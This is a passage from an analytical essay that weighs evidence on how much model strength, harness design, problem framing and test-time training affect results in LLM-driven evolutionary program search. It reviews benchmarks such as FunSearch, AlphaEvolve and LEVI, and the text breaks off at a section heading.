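The table gives each model's average over its eight runs, where higher is better:

| Model | Cost per run | Cap sets | Tuples | No-isosceles sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $20 | 388 | 510 | 89.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $8 | 382 | 561 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | $3 | 368 | 558 | 88.5 |
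| Llama 3.3 70B | $0.88 | 375 | 541 | 87.5 |
| Mistral Tiny | $0.80 | 387 | 558 | 88.5 |
| Codestral Mamba | $0.50 | 390 | 510 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.50 | 348 | 503 | 86.6 |
| Best known result | – | 512 | 672 | 110 |

Ellenberg and colleagues see little correlation between a model's cost and its results. The cap set results fit that well, since 50-cent runs did as well on average as $20 runs. The no-isosceles results fit it less well, because the two most expensive models had the two best averages, although all seven models were within three points of each other. One of DeepSeek's entries for the tuples must be wrong, because its runs are listed as ranging from 421 to 561, so their average can't have been above 544.

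Price is also only a rough guide to ability. Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap but much stronger than Mistral Tiny on general benchmarks, and it came last on all three problems. That is better evidence for the view than the price comparison. However, Gemini also produced the best single result on the tuples, 582, despite its low average there.

None of the models came close to the records on these small budgets, so the comparison is better evidence of early progress than of which model would eventually make a discovery. But spending more on one run didn't help much. Eight short Gemini runs costing $4 in total did at least as well on every problem as single runs costing $25.

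### Average quality and the best result

A discovery needs only one excellent proposal, so a model with worse proposals on average can still find the better result. *The Art of Being Difficult* (Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which FunSearch looked for lists of items that make the best-fit rule for bin packing perform badly. Over 30 trials, the small model GPT-4.1-nano reached slightly higher best scores than the more capable GPT-4.1-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini had the better average over recent proposals.

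Greater variety in the weaker model's proposals can explain such a reversal. Suppose both models' scores are normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the stronger model, and an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for the weaker. The best of ten proposals will average about 1.5 for the stronger model and 1.3 for the weaker. With a thousand proposals each, the best will average about 3.2 for the stronger model and 3.4 for the weaker. Nikoleit and colleagues also got better results with a higher sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more varied. The gap they found between the two models was small and came from a single problem, so it shows only that the stronger model had no clear advantage on that problem.

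The same work shows that how much a language model helps depends on the problem. In bin packing, a simple local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a list of numbers and tends to keep improvements, found a list for which the best-fit algorithm uses 1.478 times the optimal number of bins. FunSearch reached 1.497, and the previous record was 1.3. On a problem about the knapsack algorithm, local search scored 1.93 and FunSearch scored 646.92.

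### The 2024 benchmark

The broadest early comparison, *Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), both supports the view and complicates it. The study first tested nine models without search. Each model wrote 10,000 programs from the same prompt for each of four tasks: the I(15,10) problem, two versions of bin packing, and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

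Excluding one much older and smaller model, the average gap between the best programs and the best known results ranged from 4.21% with StarCoder to 4.63% with Claude 3 Opus. StarCoder had the smallest gap although it solved 34% of the problems on a standard programming test, compared with 85% for Claude 3 Opus. A simple search with a 7-billion-parameter model did better than all of these models. It showed the model the best program so far and replaced that program whenever a new one scored higher.

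Zhang and colleagues then compared seven of the models inside four search methods, including FunSearch. The choice of model made a significant difference for every method, except on one of the two bin packing tasks. This counts against the view, which implies that a good search evens out differences between models. However, the results don't show that generally stronger models did better. The search method also mattered. On the travelling salesman problem, one method that keeps a population of programs gave stable results with every model, while results from the simple search that keeps only the best program varied considerably.

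### How people narrow the search

Some of the success that seems to come from the search is due to the people who frame the problem. After FunSearch solved I(12,7), a smaller version of the I(15,10) problem, the team noticed that the winning program treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric sets, which made it much smaller. FunSearch found the full I(15,10) set only with this restriction. The comparison between Codey and StarCoder therefore took place after people had simplified the problem.

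FunSearch deserves some of the credit for spotting the symmetry, though Davis gives nearly all of it to Ellenberg. Three of FunSearch's five runs on I(12,7) found a full set, and all three were symmetric, even though fewer than 1% of full sets are.

Ellenberg and colleagues measured how the framing of a problem affects results on no-isosceles sets. On the 64 × 64 grid, Mistral Tiny, one of the weakest models, reached 86 points in the basic set-up and 96 when they required the set to be symmetric. GPT-4o, the most expensive model, also reached 96 in the best of the 56 runs in their model comparison. But when they had the programs choose which points to remove from a full grid instead of which to add to an empty one, the evolved removal rules did worse on average than removing points at random, even though the two formulations are mathematically equivalent.

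Prompts can contain part of the solution too. GPT-5 suggested the SLSQP routine in the AdaEvolve run, but in ShinkaEvolve people had already written it into the default prompt for circle packing, which Gideoni and colleagues reproduce. They also included a suggestion to place circles at the corners and edges, and the best known result, 2.635.

The starting program matters in a similar way. Zhai and colleagues began their 13-symbol searches from a function that FunSearch had discovered for a 9-symbol version, which sped up the search considerably. All six models in their comparison started from this function. Nikoleit and colleagues found that a fixed list of numbers was a poor starting point, because the model mostly replaced them with other numbers. A program with a simple loop started with a low score but improved more.

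People also often finish the work. FunSearch's best list for the bin packing problem contained seven items of size 0.114, five of size 0.08 and two others. Nikoleit and colleagues turned this single example into a simpler, general pattern, such as six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. The items fit exactly into two bins if the sizes stay separate, but when they arrive in random order, the best-fit method usually mixes them and needs a third bin. The team used the pattern to prove that the ratio of bins used to bins needed approaches 3/2 as the number of items grows.

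All this weakens the case for crediting the model, but gives no more reason to credit the search program. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that how a problem is formulated limits what any search method can achieve, and experts usually choose the formulation before a run begins.

### Why a stronger model may have had little to add

The main reply to this view is that the tests gave stronger models little room to improve the results. AlphaEvolve's developers agree that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. But most of the evidence above comes from short functions that rank candidates or generate lists, inside a structure people had already designed.

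Davis argues that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would be no help in FunSearch, because its prompts never identify the problem being solved. That is slightly too strong, since Romera-Paredes and colleagues let users add information about the problem in the program's comments. The argument still explains how FunSearch's results could depend little on the model, but it doesn't show that the same is true of systems with more informative prompts.

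A large number of proposals can also hide a real difference between models. Suppose one model finds a needed improvement once in 100,000 proposals and a better model finds it once in 10,000. Over 2.5 million independent proposals, both are practically certain to succeed. Over 5,000, the weaker model has a 5% chance and the better one a 39% chance. FunSearch's runs were on the larger scale, and AlphaEvolve's are closer to the smaller one. At FunSearch's scale, a test that records only whether a run succeeds would miss the tenfold difference between the models.

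The best evidence for this reply comes from comparing problems within a single system. Georgiev and colleagues tested a cheap model and an expensive one in AlphaEvolve. On the fairly easy inequality about overlapping functions, the cheap model's only disadvantage was that it needed more calls. On the harder Nikodym problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Because both comparisons used AlphaEvolve, the choice of model most likely mattered more on the second problem because of the problem itself.

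Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve runs using only stronger, more expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that a weaker model's ideas, though usually worse, can add useful variety. They also suspect that the stronger model would matter more on problems that need deeper mathematical insight.

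## The view that improving solutions step by step is a separate skill

The comparisons so far rank models by general strength, size or price, which may not reflect the ability that matters most in a search. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (April 2026), Zhang and colleagues argue that solving a problem from scratch and improving an existing solution are partly different skills. They say a generally stronger model still tends to do better, but a cheaper one can outperform it by improving solutions more reliably. If they are right, results will only loosely follow a model's general strength, because a new model can be better at most things without being much better at improving solutions.

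The argument involves three abilities. Skill at the task is how well a model solves a particular problem without search, as measured by zero-shot performance. General capability is how well it does across many kinds of task. Skill as a search operator is how well it improves the solutions in its prompt. A model might have learned a good deal about bin packing and still be poor at improving a passable packing rule that the harness puts in its prompt.

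### Fifteen models in the same harness

Zhang and colleagues built a simple harness and ran 15 models in it on eight tasks. Two were travelling salesman problems, with 30 and 60 cities, two asked for an equation that fits the motion of an oscillator, and two were versions of online bin packing. In the other two, the model wrote instructions for another language model that had to summarise dialogues or simplify text.

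Every model started from the same population of solutions. A run had 30 generations of ten proposals each (an appendix gives five for the instruction-writing tasks). The harness showed the model two or three earlier solutions at a time from the best fifth of its store. With two runs for each model and task, the study collected about 72,000 proposals for roughly $500. To measure zero-shot performance, Zhang and colleagues asked each model for 12 solutions without showing it any scored attempts and kept the best.

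Models with similar scores before the search often had very different final scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, five models had average zero-shot scores between 42.8 and 45.8, but their final averages ranged from 69.2 to 81.6. Mistral-24B, a mid-sized model with the seventh-best zero-shot average, had the highest of these final averages. DeepSeek-V3 led after one generation but finished fifth.

### How much refinement explains

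Zhang and colleagues explain these differences with two measures of how a run progresses. The rate of new best scores is the share of generations that beat everything found so far in the run. The local refinement rate is the share of valid proposals that score higher than every earlier solution in their own prompt. Suppose the prompt contains three tours of 640, 655 and 670 km, and shorter tours score higher. A proposal of 630 km counts as a refinement, but it doesn't set a new best score if the run has already found a tour of 610 km. A proposal of 650 km counts as neither, because the prompt already contains a shorter tour.

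They then tested how well each measure predicts the final score. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a set of predictors accounts for, and here the variation is between models on the same task:

| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot performance | 0.103 |
| Rate of new best scores | 0.198 |
| Zero-shot performance and rate of new best scores | 0.246 |
| Zero-shot performance and average step size | 0.204 |
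| Zero-shot performance, average step size and local refinement rate | 0.367 |

Step size is the distance between a proposal and the solutions in its prompt. The rate of new best scores explains about twice as much variation as zero-shot performance does. In the last row, a model one standard deviation above average in local refinement finishes about half a standard deviation higher, other things being equal. The coefficient for zero-shot performance falls from 0.233 to 0.144 and is no longer statistically significant.

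That last result is easy to overread. The coefficient of 0.144 (p = 0.112) has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.32, which includes the earlier value of 0.233. The coefficient would also shrink if zero-shot ability mattered a great deal but had its effect through refinement. A model with strong zero-shot ability on tours will improve them more often, so a regression that includes the improvement rate leaves little for zero-shot ability to explain. Zhang and colleagues accept that part of the effect works this way.

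The comparison is also uneven, because both refinement measures come from the same runs as the final scores they predict, an advantage the zero-shot measure didn't have. All models start from the same best solution, so the total gain in a run equals the number of new best scores times their average size. The rate alone doesn't determine the final score, since 20 gains of one point and two gains of ten points add up to the same total. But a run that goes well, for whatever reason, will tend to have both a high rate and a high final score. A fairer test would measure a model's refinement rate on seven of the tasks and use it to predict the result on the eighth.

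R² values can be low even if ability matters a lot, because each model had only two runs per task and no predictor can explain the variation due to luck. Averaging over the eight tasks removes much of that variation. On their project website, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.860 between the models' average zero-shot and average final scores, which gives an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.103 for single tasks. The single-task figure is the relevant one for choosing a model for one particular problem. The averaged figure is more informative about whether better models bring better results overall, and it leaves about a quarter of the variation to operator skill, luck and other factors.

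Zero-shot performance predicted results over the course of the search much better on some tasks than on others, with a correlation of 0.71 on one of the travelling salesman problems but close to zero on one of the equation tasks. On bin packing, the zero-shot measure was too coarse. Eight of the 15 models, ranging from GPT-4o to a Llama model with one billion parameters, scored exactly 31.5, probably because many returned the best-fit rule included in the prompt as an example, or an equivalent. The final scores of these eight ranged from 48.5 to 92.0. Because the test did not distinguish between such different models, some of what looks like a separate operator skill may be task skill that the test failed to detect.

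### Small steps near good solutions

A tour of 60 cities has 60 links between cities. Reversing one stretch of the tour replaces two links, which is often enough to remove a crossing and shorten the route. Zhang and colleagues define the distance between two tours as the share of links that differ, so this change has a distance of about 0.03. A new random tour would share only about two links with the old one, a distance of about 0.97, and would almost certainly be longer than a tour the search had already improved.

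The successful models in the study mostly made frequent small improvements to good solutions, and their proposals gradually concentrated in one region of the possible solutions. Weaker models kept moving between distant regions, with an occasional large gain followed by a long stretch without progress. Larger steps were associated with lower final scores, but this association disappeared once the regression included the local refinement rate. Large steps therefore seem to lower scores because they rarely produce an improvement.

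Novelty, meaning the distance from a proposal to the most similar earlier solution, explained almost none of the variation in final scores. This may be partly because the harness builds prompts from the best fifth of a single store, so an unusual proposal with a mediocre score has little chance of appearing in a later prompt. FunSearch uses islands partly to give such proposals more time. Zhang and colleagues note that a different selection rule could change how much novelty matters.

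They also report that novelty led to new best scores mainly when the search stayed concentrated, but their measure of concentration has a flaw. Each proposal i in a generation gets a density g_i, which is higher when more of the others resemble it. The spread of the generation is then

H = −Σ_i q_i log q_i, where q_i = g_i / Σ_k g_k

They interpret a high H as a sign that a generation is scattered. But H is highest whenever all the proposals have the same density, which is true both when they are identical and when they have nothing in common. For ten proposals, that maximum is log 10, or about 2.30. Five identical proposals and five unrelated ones give about 2.06. A low H therefore indicates that the densities are uneven, but the generation may or may not be concentrated. The finding about step size doesn't depend on this formula.

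An experiment that varied the temperature while holding the model fixed gives more direct support for the role of refinement. Zhang and colleagues ran Mistral 7B and Mistral-24B at eight temperatures each. On the travelling salesman problem, temperatures with a higher refinement rate also gave better final scores, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.92. On an equation task, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.32, and neither was significant. They conclude that refinement is a property of the whole set-up, including the prompt and temperature, not just the model.

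Newer models in more elaborate harnesses show a different pattern. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) collected 121 runs of 100 iterations with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the harnesses OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. It describes the typical run as "jackpot-then-flat". On the mathematical tasks, the best program was typically only six steps from the starting program, and most of the budget went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

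Adjusting numerical settings was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of an improvement were 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in an outside library and 1.55 times as high for changes to the program's structure. Pelleriti and colleagues used a language model to label the edits, and it was least reliable at recognising the library edits. The 15-model study counts even a large jump of this kind as a refinement, because it records only whether a proposal beats its parents. The two sets of results are therefore compatible on how often good models improve a solution, but they conflict on whether most of the improvement comes from small steps.

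Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the late, small gains need a language model. They took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned the numbers in them with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one the whole run had found. A harness that tunes numbers automatically would make this part of operator skill much less valuable.

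The travelling salesman tasks probably exaggerate the value of this skill as well. In those tasks, the model writes out the tour itself, so every small repair takes a model call. In AlphaEvolve's mathematical searches, the model writes a program that can make millions of such repairs without further model calls.

### Mixing in a weaker refiner

To test whether better refinement causes better results, rather than only correlating with them, Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of a good refiner's proposals with those of a weaker one that had a similar zero-shot score. They paired Mistral-24B with Mistral 7B on the 60-city problem, Mistral-24B with Llama 3.2 3B on a bin packing task, and DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o mini on the summarisation task. As the weaker refiner's share rose, results worsened sharply and steadily on the first two tasks and less consistently on the third. The refinement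 rate fell on all three.

In each pair, the weaker refiner was also the generally weaker model, so the same outcome would be expected if results simply rise with the model's general capability. Zhang and colleagues say that swapping models may change other things besides refinement. A pair in which the better refiner was the generally weaker model would be more informative. On bin packing, for example, Mistral-24B finished at 92.0 and the generally stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.5. If adding Gemini's proposals to a Mistral run lowered the results, general capability couldn't explain the drop.

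The experiment also seems to conflict with Georgiev and colleagues' observation that occasional proposals from a cheaper model sometimes improved AlphaEvolve's results. The harnesses may explain the difference, because a weaker model's unusual ideas are more useful in a system that maintains a variety of solutions than in one that repeatedly draws on the best so far.

The view has practical appeal because Mistral-24B is cheap. Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's cost from the text it read and wrote, and no other model achieved a larger average gain than Mistral-24B at a lower cost. If refinement is a separate skill, developers could select models for it or train models directly in it, as Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) did with an 8-billion-parameter model in *ELMER*.

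Mistral-24B's lead came largely from bin packing, where it scored 11 points more than any other model. On the equation tasks, it had the third-lowest final score of the 15 models. The scores fit a collection of task-specific skills better than a single skill at refining solutions, which should produce positive correlations between task types. Across the 15 models, final scores on the travelling salesman and bin packing tasks have a correlation of about 0.45, but the correlations for the other five pairs of task types lie between −0.37 and 0.16. These figures are noisy because there were only two runs per task.

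### Comparing the results with general capability

The study controls for skill at the task but not for general capability. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B had similar zero-shot scores on the 60-city problem, but Gemini kept improving its tours and Mistral did not. Zhang and colleagues rightly highlight this pair as evidence that zero-shot ability misses something important. But Gemini is also a much stronger model in general, so the first view would also predict that it would do better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the September 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro 132.7 points on its general capability index and Mistral 7B 111.8. The leading models have gained about 14 points a year on this index since late 2024, so the gap is roughly a year and a half of recent progress.

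Epoch AI's index covers 12 of the 15 models. The table lists them in order of their average score after the search, with index values for the versions that Zhang and colleagues most likely used:

| Model | General index | Zero-shot average | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 128 | 42.8 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 129 | 53.3 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 133 | 47.8 | 76.4 |
| Mistral Large | 129 | 45.0 | 75.7 |
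| DeepSeek-V3 | 133 | 45.8 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 115 | 35.1 | 72.2 |
| Magistral Small | 134 | 44.3 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 127 | 38.4 | 70.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 34.7 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125 | 44.5 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 130 | 29.6 | 68.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 114 | 18.0 | 59.3 |

Across 12 models, the final average correlates at about 0.5 with the general index and about 0.8 with zero-shot performance. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.5 runs from about −0.1 to 0.8. Leaving out GPT-3.5 Turbo alone lowers the two correlations to about 0.3 and 0.6. But the three models without an index value are all small and had three of the four lowest final averages, so including them would very likely strengthen the link with general capability.

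A full reanalysis would therefore probably find that generally stronger models do better in the search, but that skill at the specific tasks predicts results better. To test whether operator skill is separate, the reanalysis would also need each model's refinement rate, measured on tasks other than the one being predicted. Zhang and colleagues have published all their search data, so this is possible without new runs. If the refinement rate still predicted results once the index was in the regression, the case for a separate skill would be much stronger. If it didn't, operator skill would be the same thing as general capability. Pelleriti and colleagues' software can also rerun a saved prompt with a different model, so researchers could compare models on identical earlier solutions.

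The table's best evidence for a separate skill is the contrast between Mistral-24B and Magistral Small, which Mistral built by giving a model of the same size and family extra training in reasoning. Magistral Small scores about six points higher on the general index but finished 11 points lower after the search. Most of that difference comes from bin packing, where Magistral Small scored 64.4 and Mistral-24B scored 92.0. The two were level on the equation tasks. The more generally capable of the two Llama 3.1 models also finished lower than the other, but only by three points. With two runs per task, neither contrast is conclusive.

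Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a skill that varied independently of general capability would be unusual. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in benchmark scores among leading models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker second factor, which separates models that are good at computer use and other multi-step tasks from those that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories. For the 12 models in the table, the rank correlation between the general index and the final average is lower, at about 0.4.

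Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks may rise together either because one underlying ability improves them all or because developers are working on many separate abilities at once. In the second case, a model's skill as a search operator would keep up with the general trend only while developers trained for it or for something similar, such as repeatedly revising code.

### Newer models and longer runs

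All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their highest index value is 134. Leading models passed 160 in April 2026. The runs were also short, at 300 proposals, whereas AlphaEvolve uses thousands. Short runs favor a model that makes quick, steady gains and leave less time for a rare large improvement to affect the result.

Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026), in *MadEvolve*, provide some data on newer models. Their system searched for better algorithms for three problems in cosmology, such as reconstructing how matter was distributed in the early universe. Over four runs, seven models wrote 2,126 proposals between them. Li and colleagues counted how often each model's proposals beat the program they started from, treating failed programs as no improvement:

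| Model | Proposals | Share that improved on the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 228 | 32.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 303 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 619 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 291 | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 179 | 25.7% |
| o4-mini | 320 | 21.9% |
| GPT-5 | 186 | 20.4% |

General capability doesn't predict this order well. GPT-5 has a higher index value than Gemini 2.5 Pro but improved on the parent much less often. The four larger models together had an improvement rate of 27.9%, compared with 26.3% for the three lighter ones (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini). The comparison was uncontrolled, because not every model took part in every run and the harness kept shifting requests towards the models that had done best so far.

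Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote the best program in one run, although none of them had the highest improvement rate and GPT-5 had the lowest. The harness automatically tuned each program's numerical settings before scoring it, which may have reduced the advantage of models that are good at small adjustments. All four winners were larger models, but that could also be luck. The larger models wrote about two thirds of the proposals, so if every proposal had the same chance of being the best, they would have won all four runs about 19% of the time.

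## Whether better search can make up for a weaker model

If the results depend mainly on the search, a good enough harness should get excellent results from a cheap model. Temoor Tanveer, an independent researcher, built a system on that idea and described it in *LEVI* in May 2026. Tanveer argues that the stored programs in earlier harnesses become too alike, so those harnesses then need an expensive model to produce anything new.

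### How LEVI divides the work

LEVI begins by requesting four programs that solve the problem. Each request contains any earlier programs and an instruction to use a fundamentally different algorithm. A small model then writes variants of all four. LEVI keeps even the poor ones, because a weak program with an unusual approach may lead to a good one after a few changes.

LEVI keeps its programs in an archive that preserves variety. The archive describes each program by a few measurements, such as the number of loops and branches or the score on each test case. These measurements place the program in one of about 50 cells, and each cell keeps only its best program. Suppose a scheduling program based on sorting scores 60 and one based on a graph scores 45. If the archive kept only the top scorers overall, near-copies of the sorting program would soon crowd out the graph program. In LEVI, the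 near-copies mostly land in one cell, where they compete with each other rather than with the graph program. This protects the search from small models' tendency to repeat themselves.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash writes LEVI's four starting programs. In about 90% of the later calls, LEVI prompts a small model to make one targeted change to a stored program. It uses Qwen3-30B-A3B for this, and on five of its seven main tasks it also uses MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters but uses only 15 billion at a time. The remaining calls go to Gemini 3 Flash. For these, the harness sorts the occupied cells into three groups, shows the model the best program from each and prompts it for an approach that none of them uses.

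The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, accounts for a much larger share of the cost than of the calls. It costs $3.00 per million output tokens, while Qwen3-30B-A3B costs $0.30. If there is one Gemini call for every nine Qwen calls and their replies are equally long, Gemini accounts for about half of the spending on output.

### A comparison that changes the model and the harness

Tanveer compared LEVI with published results from five other harnesses running GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The seven tasks come from research on computer systems:

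| Task | Best earlier result | LEVI | Earlier budget | LEVI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying data between clouds (lower is better) | 623.69 | 578.10 | $15 | $4.50 |
| Expert load balancing | 0.1453 | 0.1523 | $15 | $4.50 |
| Reordering tables for a language model | 0.7750 | 0.7985 | $20 | $4.50 |
| Prism | 26.37 | 26.26 | $15 | $4.50 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4,348 | 4,464 | $20 | $12.50 |
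| Interruptible machines, several regions | 66.7 | 72.4 | $25 | $4.50 |
| Interruptible machines, one region | 51.4 | 51.7 | $30 | $4.50 |

LEVI has the best score on six of the seven tasks, all except Prism. Its budget was 3.3 to 6.7 times smaller on every task except transaction scheduling, where it was 1.6 times smaller. The loss on Prism is probably larger than the reported scores show, because the comparison leaves out Liu and colleagues' best EvoX run with GPT-5, which scored 30.52.

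These results are good evidence that a newer harness with mostly small models can beat older harnesses with frontier models. But the harness and the models changed together, so the table can't show how much each contributed. It also has no entry for LEVI with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. If that combination did much better than LEVI with mostly small models, the gains from better search and stronger models would add up, and the best results would still come from the best models.

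In a smaller test, Tanveer ran LEVI and three other harnesses with the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, allowing 750 evaluations per run and three runs each. On transaction scheduling, scored on a different scale from the table above, LEVI averaged 67.6, OpenEvolve 59.9 and GEPA 54.4. On the task with interruptible machines, LEVI came close to its final score after about 50 evaluations, while OpenEvolve needed more than 600 to get near that level. Most of LEVI's advantage seems to come from its varied starting programs. Without them, its average fell from 68.3 to 62.8 on transaction scheduling and from 50.2 to 42.3 on the machine task. So a better harness can greatly improve a small model's results, at least on these two tasks.

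*FrugalEvo* (2026) comes closer to testing every combination of models and search system. On the 26-circle packing problem, OpenEvolve's best score was 2.63598 with two GPT-5.6 models and a $2 budget, and 2.59800 with two cheaper GLM-5.3 models and a $1 budget. In the FrugalEvo harness, the best scores were 2.635996 and 2.635990, so the gap almost vanished. However, the best runs of many systems end at about 2.636 on this problem, so a stronger model could not have scored noticeably higher.

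### Where substitution stops

LEVI's own ablation is more informative, because it removes the larger model and leaves the harness in place. Each version had three runs of $0.50 per task:

| Version | Transaction scheduling | Interruptible machines | Expert load balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete LEVI | 64.7 | 51.6 | 63.9 |
| Small model only | 67.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| Both models, no division of work | 66.4 | 51.2 | 60.5 |

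On transaction scheduling, LEVI did slightly better without Gemini 3 Flash. The difference could be luck, because the scores overlap: the complete system's runs ranged from 62.9 to 67.9 and the small model's from 65.6 to 69.5. Still, the results show no sign that the larger model helped. Nearly all the good programs for this task belong to one family of greedy methods, so a search can succeed by refining the approach it already has.

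On expert load balancing, by contrast, every run with Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than every run with the small model alone. Some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and the task is to distribute copies of them over processors so that no processor is overloaded. The three runs with the small model alone ended between 57.16 and 57.22 with essentially the same greedy program, while the three with Gemini 3 Flash reached 60.0, 65.5 and 66.1. If the larger model made no difference, its three runs would take the top three places only one time in 20.

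The program from the 60.0 run bases the number of copies of each expert on the square root of that expert's load, so the busiest experts don't take too many slots. It then puts copy *i* in slot (31*i* + shift) mod 288. Each processor has nine slots, so consecutive copies land on different processors, and because 31 and 288 have no common factor, every slot gets exactly one copy. The small model, Qwen, could surely write such a line of code, but it didn't find a comparable approach in three runs, even though the harness prompted it for new approaches as often as it had prompted Gemini.

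The version in the last row of the table sent the same share of calls to the larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, but only for ordinary edits. It achieved about half of the improvement on load balancing, and one of its three runs got stuck at 57.14. Here, how much the search gained from the stronger model depended on how the harness used it, but the harness couldn't replace that model.

### When cheap proposals save money

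LEVI saves on model calls partly by testing more programs, which Tanveer notes is less attractive when each test takes hours. The AlphaEvolve experiments by Georgiev and colleagues can be used to estimate where this saving ends. On the inequality about overlapping functions, they ran the cheap model 50 times and the expensive one 20 times. The cheap model needed twice as many calls, but it could beat the published bound for a few dollars in model fees.

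That figure leaves out the evaluator. Suppose an expensive call costs *m*, a cheap call costs *m*/*k*, and testing a proposal costs *e*. If the cheap model needs *r* times as many proposals, it is cheaper overall when

r(m/k + e) < m + e, or equivalently e < m(1 − r/k) / (r − 1)

If a model whose calls are 30 times cheaper needs twice as many proposals, it saves money as long as a test costs less than about 0.93 times as much as a call to the expensive model. For an expensive call of ten cents, that limit is about nine cents per test. If the cheap model needs ten times as many proposals, the limit drops to less than one cent.

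This ratio tends to rise on harder problems, so the saving is likely to shrink as problems get harder. There is no saving when the cheap model can't reach the result at all, as on the Nikodym problem.

### Training a small model on the problem

Test-time training is another way to get more from a weak model, because it improves the model on one problem without requiring general progress in language models.

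*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (Surina, Mansouri and colleagues, 2025) introduced EvoTune, which adds training to a FunSearch-style search. EvoTune compares programs written from the same prompt and trains the model to prefer the higher scorers. The paper tested three models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters on bin packing, the travelling salesman problem and a puzzle about fitting blocks into a grid. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a simplified version of OpenEvolve with models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

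TTT-Discover, from Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent result. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the reward and a larger β puts more weight on the best attempts. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The steady model has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.1. With β = 10, however, the expected value of exp(βR) is about 148 for the steady model and 2,200 for the erratic one, so training favours the model that occasionally does something exceptional.

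The table compares each trained model with the same model in a search without training. EvoTune's scores are the average distance from the optimum for the 50 best programs, over ten runs. ThetaEvolve's scores are averages of three runs. The TTT-Discover row gives single results on Erdős' minimum overlap problem, which concerns the differences between two sets of whole numbers.

| System and model | Problem | With training | Without training |
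|---|---|---|---|
| EvoTune, Llama 3.2 1B | Bin packing (lower is better) | 3.73 | 4.35 |
| EvoTune, Granite 3.1 2B | Bin packing (lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.33 |
| ThetaEvolve, ProRL 1.5B | Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.350 | 2.099 |
| ThetaEvolve, distilled Qwen3 8B | Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63598 | 2.63595 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380876 | 0.380965 |

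Training helped in every row. In eight of EvoTune's nine combinations of model and task, 16,000 programs with training gave a better result than 22,400 without it. Surina and colleagues acknowledge that training takes extra computing and leave open whether the gains justify it. ThetaEvolve gave its untrained models more attempts than its trained ones. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it ran 600 rounds of 512 programs without training and 200 rounds with it. TTT-Discover's comparison is less fair, because OpenEvolve's long prompts exceeded the model's limit on text length, which cut off many of its replies.

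Some of the trained models also beat systems that used stronger models. ThetaEvolve's best circle packing with the 8-billion-parameter model beat AlphaEvolve's, which came from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro. In a past programming contest about production planning, TTT-Discover scored 848.41 million points, while the previous best AI entry, which used Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, had scored 848.37 million. In both cases the method made up for a weaker model, but the margins were small and the systems may have had very different budgets.

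Training depends on good search to be useful. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by trying to minimize the running time of a program for graphics processors. Search without training got the time down to 2,061 microseconds, and adding training cut it to 1,203. Training without reusing earlier programs got it down only to 5,274.

### Training compared with a better model

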